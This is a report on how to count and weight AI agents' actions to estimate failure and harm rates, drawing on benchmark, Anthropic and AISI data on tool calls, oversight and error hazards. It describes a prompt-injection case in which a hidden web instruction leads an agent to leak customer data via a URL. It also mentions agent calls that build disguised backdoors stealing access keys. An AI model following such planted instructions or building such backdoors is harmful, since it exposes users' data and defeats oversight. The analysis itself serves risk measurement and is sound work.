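With batching, Opus 4.8 took about half as many steps and made two and a half times as many tool calls on the same tasks. If it caused one harmful failure per hundred tasks with or without batching, turning batching on would raise the failure rate from one in 19,050 steps to one in 10,300 steps, but lower it from one in 19,050 tool calls to one in 48,180 tool calls. An operator could therefore report that its agent had become almost twice as dangerous or less than half as dangerous, depending on the unit it chose, even though the number of harms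 was the same.

Batching might also change the real risk. If the first click in a batch opens the wrong window, the agent makes the rest of its clicks there before it can notice the mistake. Failures would then cluster within batches, so a step would be closer to an independent trial than a tool call is.

Tool calls differ somewhat between models. The Claude models use a dedicated tool for controlling the computer, while the others write short pieces of code that move the mouse and press keys. One piece of code can contain several clicks.

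### From requests to steps

*OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the original OSWorld. A million user requests would therefore involve about 318 million actions at the newer benchmark's average, or 30 million at the original's. With the batched version of Opus 4.7, the estimate would be nearly 600 million.

Most of this spread comes from the choice of tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about two minutes in the original OSWorld and 1.6 hours in OSWorld 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 253 steps on OSWorld 2.0 but 45.8 on MyPCBench, which tests agents on a simulated personal computer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives an average of 27.8 steps for smartphone agents on the 201 tasks of MobileWorld.

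Scaling step counts by the time tasks take people doesn't work. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take people about 48 times as long as those in the original OSWorld, but agents take only about ten times as many steps. One reason may be that the tests stop at 500 steps. Another is that agents leave most of the tasks unfinished, so the counts often cover only the steps before an agent gave up or wrongly treated the task as finished.

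For a product like Comet, the benchmarks with shorter tasks are the better guide. Yang and colleagues found that the most common tasks were help with course exercises (9.4% of agentic queries), summarising research (6.7%), editing documents and forms (6.6%) and searching for products (6.4%). These sound more like two-minute jobs than like the reimbursement claim in OSWorld 2.0, where the agent has to follow a guide, match receipts to bank records and react to an email that arrives halfway through. Yang and colleagues also point out that users may delegate only parts of a job. OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, rejected tasks that were too simple.

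Even 30 steps per request may be too high an estimate for real use. Coding agents made 25 tool calls per request in the controlled tests by Chang and colleagues but only 7.6 per turn in Copilot's telemetry. If computer use has a similar gap, 30 steps on a benchmark would correspond to about 9 in real use. A range of 10 to 50 steps per request seems defensible for everyday browser agents, though no published log confirms it. At that rate, ChatGPT agent's four million weekly users at its peak would have generated 40 million to 200 million steps a week if each made one request. The number of requests per user is unknown, so the true figure could be several times higher.

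### Salesforce's agentic work units

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, began publishing a count of "agentic work units" in February 2026. Its post introducing the measure, *The Agentic Work Unit*, defines a unit as one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent, which may be processing a prompt, completing a chain of reasoning or invoking a tool. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) gives decisions, updated records and triggered workflows as examples.

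Salesforce's definition combines units that nest inside each other. The discount-code bug fix had 2 requests, 11 model calls and 10 tool calls. Counting only the user's requests gives 2 units. Adding the 2 completed chains of reasoning and the 10 tool calls gives 14. If the 11 model calls count as the prompts processed, in place of the 2 requests, the total is 23. The definition doesn't specify which count is correct.

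The count has grown very quickly. The table combines figures from the introductory post, Salesforce's quarterly results and its later explainer, *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?*

| Quarter ending | Units in the quarter | Total to date | Units from service agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 771 million | 2.4 billion | 129 million |
| April 2026 | 1.6 billion | 3.8 billion | 232 million |
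| July 2026 | 3.2 billion | 7.0 billion | – |
| October 2026 | 7.2 billion | 15.2 billion | – |

The 7.0 billion units up to July and the 7.2 billion in the next quarter add up to 14.2 billion, a billion less than the published total. In its July-quarter results, Salesforce (2026) counted units "across Agentforce and Slack" (Agentforce is its agent product). By the October quarter, Salesforce (2026) had widened the count to its whole platform, including two newly added agents, Fin and Qualified. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company compared the 7.2 billion with a restated 4 billion for an earlier period.

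If that period is the July quarter, which Salesforce originally put at 3.2 billion, the restatement accounts for 0.8 billion of the missing 1 billion. Growth over the quarter would then be 80%, compared with the 125% calculated from the two published figures. In the spring, 2.4 billion plus 1.6 billion became 3.8 billion, a smaller mismatch that rounding alone can't explain.

Much of the count has little to do with agents acting on the world. Service agents, which deal with customers, produced about one unit in six in the January quarter and one in seven in the April quarter. The rest came from agents that help employees and from features such as Slack's AI search and file summaries, which can mislead readers but don't change customer records.

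Along with its first totals, Salesforce (2026) reported processing more than 19 trillion tokens. That is about 8,000 tokens per unit, which suggests that a typical unit is closer to one or a few model calls than to a long job. The token count may include work that produces no units, which would make the real ratio lower.

Robert Kramer of Moor Insights and Strategy, in a trade article reposted by longform.social, criticises the measure for ignoring quality, since a triggered workflow counts even if the agent didn't resolve the issue correctly. This is a fair complaint about measuring an agent's value, but it is an advantage for measuring exposure, because the denominator of a failure rate has to include failed attempts. The bigger problem is that the measure mixes units, which Salesforce could fix by publishing a separate count of tools invoked.

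Automation companies such as Zapier and UiPath may have counters like this too, but the comparison here covers only Salesforce's.

### Calls and downloads for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard, created by Anthropic, for connecting models to tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its product can set up an MCP server, and each request to that server is close to a tool call in the ordinary sense. A count of these requests would be very useful for measuring exposure, but Salesforce reports only their growth, which doesn't show how many there were. Weekly calls to its MCP servers rose more than sixfold in the October quarter. For the quarter before, Millward (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*, quotes a sixfold rise in MCP and command-line calls combined.

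The most commonly cited measure of MCP's popularity is 97 million monthly downloads. According to *MCP Hit 97M Downloads* (wowhow, 2026), this figure combines downloads of two software development kits, the TypeScript and Python libraries that programmers install to build MCP connections. wowhow dates the figure to March 2026, but *MCP Hits 79K GitHub Stars* (Noqta, 2026) already included it on 21 February, and *MCP's 97 million installs show agent infrastructure is settling around boring standards* (Tiny Core Studios, 2026) still used it on 4 May. Monthly downloads of a fast-growing standard are unlikely to stay the same for months, so the later articles are probably repeating an old figure. All three sources are secondary, and a search found no first-hand statement of the figure.

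Tiny Core Studios warns that installs are an imperfect proxy for production use. A build server that tests a program fifty times a day may download the kit fifty times without any agent running, so the number of downloads doesn't set even a lower limit on the number of tool calls. A company can also install the kit once and then handle millions of calls.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 MCP tools to see what agents can do, and presents this as a complement to studies of platforms. As a measure of exposure, the number of tools has the same weakness as the number of downloads, since one tool may handle a million calls and another none. The next section describes the paper's classification of tools.

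### Adding the counters together

| Counter | Latest value | Period | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet queries | Hundreds of millions, including ordinary questions | 9 July to 22 October 2025 | A user's request |
| ChatGPT agent | Below 1 million | A week, some months after July 2025 | A paying user |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 million | A week in July 2026 | A user of either product |
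| Salesforce agentic work units | 7.2 billion | August to October 2026 | A prompt, a chain of reasoning or a tool call |
| MCP development kits | 97 million | A month, by February 2026 | A download |

Adding these rows wouldn't give an industry total, even if they were all converted to the same period, because their units differ and the counts can overlap. Suppose a salesperson asks a browser agent to change a customer's phone number, and the agent does it through Salesforce's MCP server. The browser's maker records one agentic query and one active user. Salesforce records at least one MCP call and perhaps one or more agentic work units. The download count doesn't change, because somebody installed the kit months ago. If the agent had clicked through Salesforce's website instead, it might have taken 20 steps to make the same change, and Salesforce's counters might have recorded nothing.

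## Which tool calls have consequences

Reading a customer's phone number and deleting the customer's account each count as one tool call. To count only consequential actions, someone has to classify the calls, and there are too many for people to read, so the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both used a language model as the classifier. The institute found that tools that can change something rose to 65% of downloads. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actual calls appeared irreversible.

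### Anthropic's sample of a million calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, randomly sampled from the public API that other companies use to build products on Claude models. Claude read each call with its context, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far, and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently.

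Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering. The software company Cosmic lists the shares as 49.7% for software, 9.1% for back-office automation and 4.0% for finance and accounting.

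The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with high risk or high autonomy:

| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
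| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking whether a system is running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Risk and irreversibility are different. Retrieving a medical record changes nothing, yet its risk score is twice that of trading cryptocurrency. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but a mistaken one does little damage. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions is therefore not the share of actions that are dangerous or consequential. Of the three consequential actions in the discount-code bug fix, only the chat message was arguably irreversible.

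The scores are also hard to use as weights. Anthropic treats them as comparative, so a score of 6 doesn't mean three times the expected damage of a score of 2. A group's average can be low even when a few of its calls are very dangerous. The analysis also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers.

Even if irreversible calls are rare, sessions that contain one may be common. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 30% of sessions with 44 calls would contain at least one, as would 87% of sessions with 250 calls. The true shares are probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely concentrated in certain products, such as those that send email.

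### Supervision of longer tasks

People supervise complex work less closely. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks also usually need more calls, so the number of unsupervised calls per task must grow faster than the unsupervised share, which rose from 13% to 33%. For example, a simple task with 10 calls would have about one unsupervised call, and a complex task with 200 calls would have 66.

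Anthropic suggests two reasons why people oversee agents less closely on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. The API data don't show users' experience, but the Claude Code data do. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and by about 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%.

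Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching it and stepping in rather than by approving its actions. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Watching is a reasonable way to supervise edits to a file, because the user can stop the agent and restore the old version. It is much less useful for an email to a customer, because the email has already gone by the time the user sees it. For irreversible actions, the rise in auto-approval therefore matters more than the rise in interruptions. Most interruptions also aren't clearly about preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because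 Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of these stops, it requested approval before taking an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and a count of stops doesn't show how many harmful actions Claude took without stopping.

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses outside telemetry from Claude Code, found low supervision in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Supervision counted as low if a person was active for at most 30% of the turn. Part of the difference follows from the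 definitions, because a turn runs between human inputs and can only become very long if nobody types. Some long turns also contain few actions. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt led to around 10 actions on average, not far from Copilot's 7.6 tool calls per turn. The typical figure was 5 for novices and 12 for experts. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which command to run. A user may therefore be "in the loop" without having chosen, or even considered, the command that causes harm.

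The share of sessions mainly for operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. This work is more likely than writing code to affect live systems, so the share of actions that are irreversible may have risen since the February study. The follow-up excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is substantial and presumably has the least supervision.

### How reliable is the 0.8%?

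A small share is hard to measure with an imperfect classifier, because errors on the common category can outnumber the rare cases. Two error rates matter: the detection rate, which is the share of irreversible calls that the classifier labels correctly, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of reversible calls that it wrongly labels irreversible. Together they give:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

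If Claude misses half of the irreversible calls and raises no false alarms, a measured share of 0.8% means the true share is 1.6%. If it detects all of them but also mislabels 0.4% of the reversible calls, the true share is only 0.4%. In that case, half of the calls it labelled irreversible would actually be reversible, even though a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be very good by most standards.

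Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting the customers' calls. The post gives no error rate for the irreversible label. It does describe the errors on human involvement. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes saw one who wasn't there, for example when the agent was only analysing a message that a person had written. The 73% is therefore an upper limit. (A footnote gives 80% as the upper limit for direct human oversight, although in the main text 80% is the share with any safeguard.)

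Simulated actions could make the 0.8% too high. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades Claude orders are executed, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts are security evaluations. Customers may also have a review step that Anthropic can't see, so an email that looks sent may still be waiting for an employee's approval.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Some commands look harmless but run a file that does damage. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, gives the example of a command that runs a Python script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. Cursor's classifier can therefore open files in the user's workspace before deciding whether to allow a command. Claude could read the conversation that accompanied each API call, but it couldn't open files that the conversation didn't show.

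Claude could see what the agent had done earlier in the same conversation but not what it did afterwards, and Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. A call that copies a password into a temporary file would therefore look reversible even if the agent published the file ten minutes later.

Anthropic sampled calls rather than deployments, so deployments that make many calls are over-represented, a form of length bias. For example, if ten customer-service agents each make five calls, including one that sends an email, and one coding agent makes 950 calls and sends nothing, only 1% of the calls are irreversible, but ten of the eleven agents take an irreversible action. Anthropic's sampling is correct for measuring exposure in tool calls, but the 0.8% is not the share of agents or tasks that can do something irreversible.

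The post also doesn't report how often the irreversible calls had human oversight. If they had it as often as other calls, about 0.2% of all calls would be irreversible and lack it, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. That share would be more useful for assessing safety than either of the published ones.

The 0.8% figure is good evidence that most calls through Anthropic's API were reversible in early 2026. It isn't precise enough to tell whether the true irreversible share was 0.5% or 1.5%, and for an operator that makes hundreds of millions of calls, that difference is millions of irreversible actions. It also isn't a reliable estimate for a different product, because an agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share, and one that only searches documents might have none.

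### The AI Security Institute's classification of tools

The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI agents used?* classifies tools rather than calls. It covers 177,436 Model Context Protocol tools from 19,388 public servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

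Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

The contrast with Anthropic's 0.8% comes mostly from different definitions. The institute counts an edit to a local file as an action, even though the agent can usually undo it. The institute also measured what tools allow, while Anthropic looked at what agents did with them. The institute therefore counts a browser tool as an action tool even if an agent only uses it to read news.

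The download shares cover only the 3,854 servers that the researchers could match to download figures. The researchers assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. A server with one tool that deletes records and nine that read them therefore adds one action and nine other uses per download, however often agents call each tool. The researchers describe their figures as relative trends that may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

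The institute published a human check of its classifier. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model on 81%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7. This level of agreement is adequate for a class that makes up a third of all tools, but the classifier would be of little use for a category that makes up less than 1%, unless the disagreements almost never involved that category.

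The study also rated how much was at stake, using a US survey in which workers said how much their decisions affect other people, money or their employer's reputation. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was an exception, with more tools than expected for a high-stakes field, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the rating describes the whole occupation, and a tool may do only a minor part of the job. The medical tools in the data, for example, can process images but can't authorise prescriptions. The study recommends a finer classification, which might separate actions by duration, reversibility and consequence.

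A tool's name isn't enough to classify its calls this way, since more than a third of the calls in AgentLogs were shell commands, which can do almost anything. Scans of the tools' code don't show what an agent does when it calls them either. Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, reports that Island scanned 475,865 tools and found that 36% of server builds matched a rule it had prioritised for security review, though these matches weren't confirmed vulnerabilities.

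### Weighting a call

An operator that can classify its calls can go further and give each one a weight. The aim is the same as for insurers: exposure should be proportional to expected loss. An engineering post by Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that one could do. If every call is equally likely to go wrong, the weight needs to reflect only the damage and the chance that nobody prevents it. Four factors cover most of this:

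weight = reversibility × reach × privilege × review

Reversibility is the share of the damage that would remain after someone tried to undo the action. It is close to 0 for an edit with a saved earlier version and close to 1 for a message that a customer has read. Backups lower this share only if they work, so an operator should estimate it from a recovery test.

Reach is the number of people, records or systems an action affects, relative to a reference case. A message to ten thousand customers has much greater reach than a message to one, although each may be a single tool call.

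The more privilege an agent has, the further its mistakes can reach beyond the intended target. An agent that means to delete one customer's record can do far more damage with an administrator's credentials than with access to that record alone. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security officers, recommends asking what actions an agent can take and under whose identity. An agent's privileges can grow even when its calls stay the same. A year before its engineering post, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but it now does so routinely.

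Review is the probability that a harmful call gets past the checks made before execution. It is 1 if nobody checks the call, and 0.2 if a reviewer catches four out of five harmful calls. An operator can measure it in a test environment by mixing harmful proposals with ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones the reviewer approves. An approved action may not have had a human reviewer. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's auto mode, model-based classifiers take over the approvals. Review after execution belongs under reversibility because it can only limit damage that has already begun.

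Some of this information is available before an agent runs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al.) proposes scoring the code that controls an agent for its impact, which depends on the agent's actions and environment, and for the oversight it allows. These scores could help to set privilege and review, which depend largely on the configuration. Reach varies from call to call, so the operator also needs each call's arguments.

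### A thousand calls at the online shop

This example uses 1,000 tool calls by the agents of the small online shop from the bug fix. The reference case is an unreviewed email to a single customer, which has a weight of one. All of the weights are invented.

| Kind of call | Number | Reversibility | Reach | Privilege | Review | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching the shop's code | 700 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
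| Editing files and running tests on a developer's machine | 280 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| Pushing branches and opening pull requests | 12 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Emailing one customer after an employee has read the draft | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Emailing one customer without review | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deleting old records from the live customer database as administrator, after approval | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
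| All calls | 1,000 | | | | | | 7.68 |

The thousand calls include 20 consequential actions, 8 of which are irreversible. The weighted total is 7.68 opportunities, more than half of which comes from a single deletion.

If the operator divides harms by weighted opportunities, it has to measure the harms on the same scale. A bad email to one customer counts as 1, and a botched deletion counts as 20, the product of its scores for reversibility, reach and privilege. Review is left out of the harm figure because any harm that occurred had already got past review. If one call in 100,000 goes wrong, whatever its kind, 40 million calls with this mix would contain 400 mistakes, but the expected damage would equal that of about three bad emails.

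The weighted total reflects changes that don't affect a plain count. If the shop turned on full auto-approval, the review factor for the six emails and the deletion would rise to one. The weighted total would then almost quadruple, from 7.68 to 28.48, even though the agents would still make the same thousand calls.

But the total also depends heavily on guesses. If the deletion had a reach of 100 instead of 10, the total would be almost 44. Classification errors matter too. If 1% of the 700 apparent reads were really unreviewed emails, they would add 7 to the total and nearly double it. An operator could also make its safety record look better by changing a weight, so one that wants others to trust its weighted figure should publish the number of calls of each kind alongside the weights. Readers could then try their own weights.

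Ideally, operators would estimate the weights from past harms, but most will have too few. They can at least set the weights before they look at the failures, and check whether their conclusions still hold if the largest weight changes tenfold.

### Harm from a sequence of harmless calls

*How are AI agents used?* notes that some agent actions are harmful only in combination with others. Weighting may miss these harms because it assumes that the risk of a session is the sum of the risks of its calls. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies four places where an attacker can strike. One is the "composition surface", meaning the risk that emerges when several tools, servers or agents interact in one workflow.

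At the online shop, an agent might read a file of customers' addresses and then open a supplier's web page on which an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent follows them and requests a page from the attacker's server, with the customer data in the URL. The server records the URL, so the attacker now has the data. All three calls look like reading, so a classifier based on tool type would give each a weight of zero.

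Weighting can account for harm that simply adds up. If an agent wrongly pays 300 refunds of $9 each, the loss is the same as for one refund of $2,700, and weights proportional to the amount give the right total. The total is wrong when one call changes what another can do. Saving a script on a developer's machine is harmless by itself, and so is a scheduled job that runs whatever is in a certain folder. But if the agent saves a faulty script in that folder, the job may run it that night on the live database.

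Weighting could still account for such a sequence if one call does the damage, the whole sequence is in one conversation, and a good classifier reads all of it. In the data theft, the last web request does the damage, and a classifier could give it a high weight if its input included the address and the source of the data. Weighting doesn't work for the faulty script, because the harmful step happens after the session has ended and the agent makes no further call.

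The number of possible combinations of calls also grows faster than the number of calls. A session with 4 calls contains 6 pairs, while one with 250 calls contains 31,125, so about 60 times as many calls produce over 5,000 times as many pairs. Nearly all pairs are harmless, so this doesn't make the longer session 5,000 times as dangerous. But if even a tiny share of pairs can cause harm, adding up a separate weight for each call will underestimate risk most in long sessions.

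Weighting single calls is therefore unsafe for several kinds of session:

- Sessions in which the agent can read private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, and has any way to send information out, including an ordinary web request.
- Sessions that leave something behind for later use, such as a script, a scheduled job, a changed permission or a note in the agent's memory.
- Sessions that divide the work among subagents or several servers, so that no single log contains the whole sequence.
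- Long sessions in which the agent has dropped or summarised earlier instructions that limited what it could do.

When tool calls that look harmless individually could cause harm together, an operator can count the whole session as one opportunity for harm and weight it by the worst outcome that its combined permissions allow. This will overstate the exposure of most sessions, but it avoids counting a dangerous one as zero.

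Weighting by call is easier to defend when sessions are short, the agent has a few narrow tools and reads no outside content, and its work has no lasting effects beyond the actions in the log. Anthropic advises security officers that the risk specific to agents is near zero when an agent reads nothing an attacker could have written. That may be true of attacks, but such an agent can still misunderstand its user and delete the wrong database, so its irreversible calls should keep their full weight.

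Tool calls in separate sessions could also combine to cause harm. *How are AI agents used?* raises the possibility of an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at the same time and a bank runs short of cash. Each withdrawal would be legitimate and made for a customer who wanted it. The study describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. To measure exposure to them, a regulator would have to count how many agents can act on the same bank at once, which no single operator can see in its own logs.

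## Failures per action and per run in tests and incidents

The failure rates in the examples so far, such as one harmful call in 100,000, are made up. Researchers have measured real rates, but mostly for agents failing to finish a task, which usually harms nobody. These measurements still matter for exposure because they can test whether an agent's hundredth step is no more likely to go wrong than its first, as the conversion from actions to sessions assumes. The evidence on dangerous behaviour consists of a few tests and incidents from 2026, and the rates vary enormously with the denominator.

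### A half-life for agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a person needs for them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original results, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

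Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that one assumption explains the lower success on longer tasks fairly well: the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This chance is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success declines with length in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

success rate = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, or half-life. The formula has the same form as (1 − p)^n, the probability of a session without failures, with human minutes in place of tool calls. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of its four-hour tasks. Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier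 mistakes.

The half-life model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons that are a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, so the agents fell short of the predicted third fairly consistently.

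Later analysts fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, the shape κ, to Ord's formula:

success rate = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^κ)

A shape of 1 gives the constant hazard again, while a lower shape means the hazard falls during the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Fergus Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.75, an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete 31% of its two-hour tasks, rather than the 25% expected under a constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that agents' hazard rates decline during a task. If this were also true of harmful failures, an operator that tested its agent only in short sessions would overestimate the risk per action in long ones.

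### Hard tasks fail first

Zhao argues that these curves can't show what happens within a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, which is the average of 81% for easy tasks and 1% for hard ones.

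A single constant hazard would have given 25%. The agent's chance of failing is the same in every hour of any given task, but nearly all the long successes come from easy tasks, so an analyst who saw only the two averages would conclude that the agent became more reliable in its second hour. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and af Wåhlberg's objection about low-mileage drivers has the same logic.

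Running the same task twice can separate the two explanations. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 1% if it is hard, or 41% on average. One run of a two-hour task has the same success rate. Zhao proves that the two rates are equal for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the hazard within each task is constant and the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the matching task is shorter than two hours.

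Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. For the most capable models, the median estimates imply that two successes on a one-hour task are about as likely as one success on a task of 1.3 or 1.4 hours, which points to a rising hazard. Neither release contained clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model.

Runs that start together may share a fault, such as an overloaded server, which would make their results agree and could make the hazard falsely appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. All five of the most capable models in the older release still showed a rising hazard, as did three of five in the newer one. However, the newer result disappeared for all ten of that release's most capable models when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

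A rising hazard in this analysis could mean that an agent's errors compound, or that a task which takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no task at two lengths.

Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Ten runs of one test task therefore give much less information than single runs of ten tasks, for the same reason that calls from one session give less than the same number of calls from many sessions.

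These studies measure failures against human time, not per action. Each agent step in OSWorld 2.0 corresponds to almost five times as much human time as a step in the original OSWorld. If the hazard per human minute were the same in both, the hazard per step would also be almost five times as high on OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks. An operator therefore needs its own data on steps to convert a half-life in minutes to a failure rate per tool call.

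### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same task at many lengths. The researchers gave the models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of common words. In every turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

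A turn counted as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, even if the previous one was already wrong. One mistake therefore doesn't make every later turn a failure, and any decline in accuracy has to come from new mistakes. This matters when comparing the results with what we would expect if errors were independent across turns.

Five of the seven models in the first experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which would not happen if failures were independent.

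Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation grew longer, whatever it contained, or because the model continued a pattern of errors in its own earlier answers. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

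Larger models stayed accurate for longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training rewards these models for success rather than for likely continuations, or because their old reasoning is removed from the conversation. Removing the history also reduced the effect of earlier errors on non-thinking models.

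An agent that conditions on its own errors will produce clustered failures, since the first mistake in a session makes the next one more likely. Its failure rate per action will also depend on how long the test sessions are. This effect may be weaker than it was in 2025, because leading agents now generally run on thinking models. But the evidence that thinking removes it comes from one family of models on an addition task. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks, including one for online shopping.

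The experiment may also exaggerate the difficulty of long tasks, because its measure of whole-task success doesn't allow for corrections. A coding agent can run its tests, notice a mistake and fix it.

Sinha and colleagues also derive how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to one half. With a constant accuracy p per step, where p is now the chance of success, it is:

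number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a failure, and 99.9% accuracy raises that to 693 steps. A small-looking improvement in accuracy therefore allows much longer tasks, but it doesn't necessarily make sessions safer. If users respond to a tenfold drop in the failure rate per step by giving the agent jobs ten times as long, half of all sessions will still contain a failure.

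### Failing a task and causing harm

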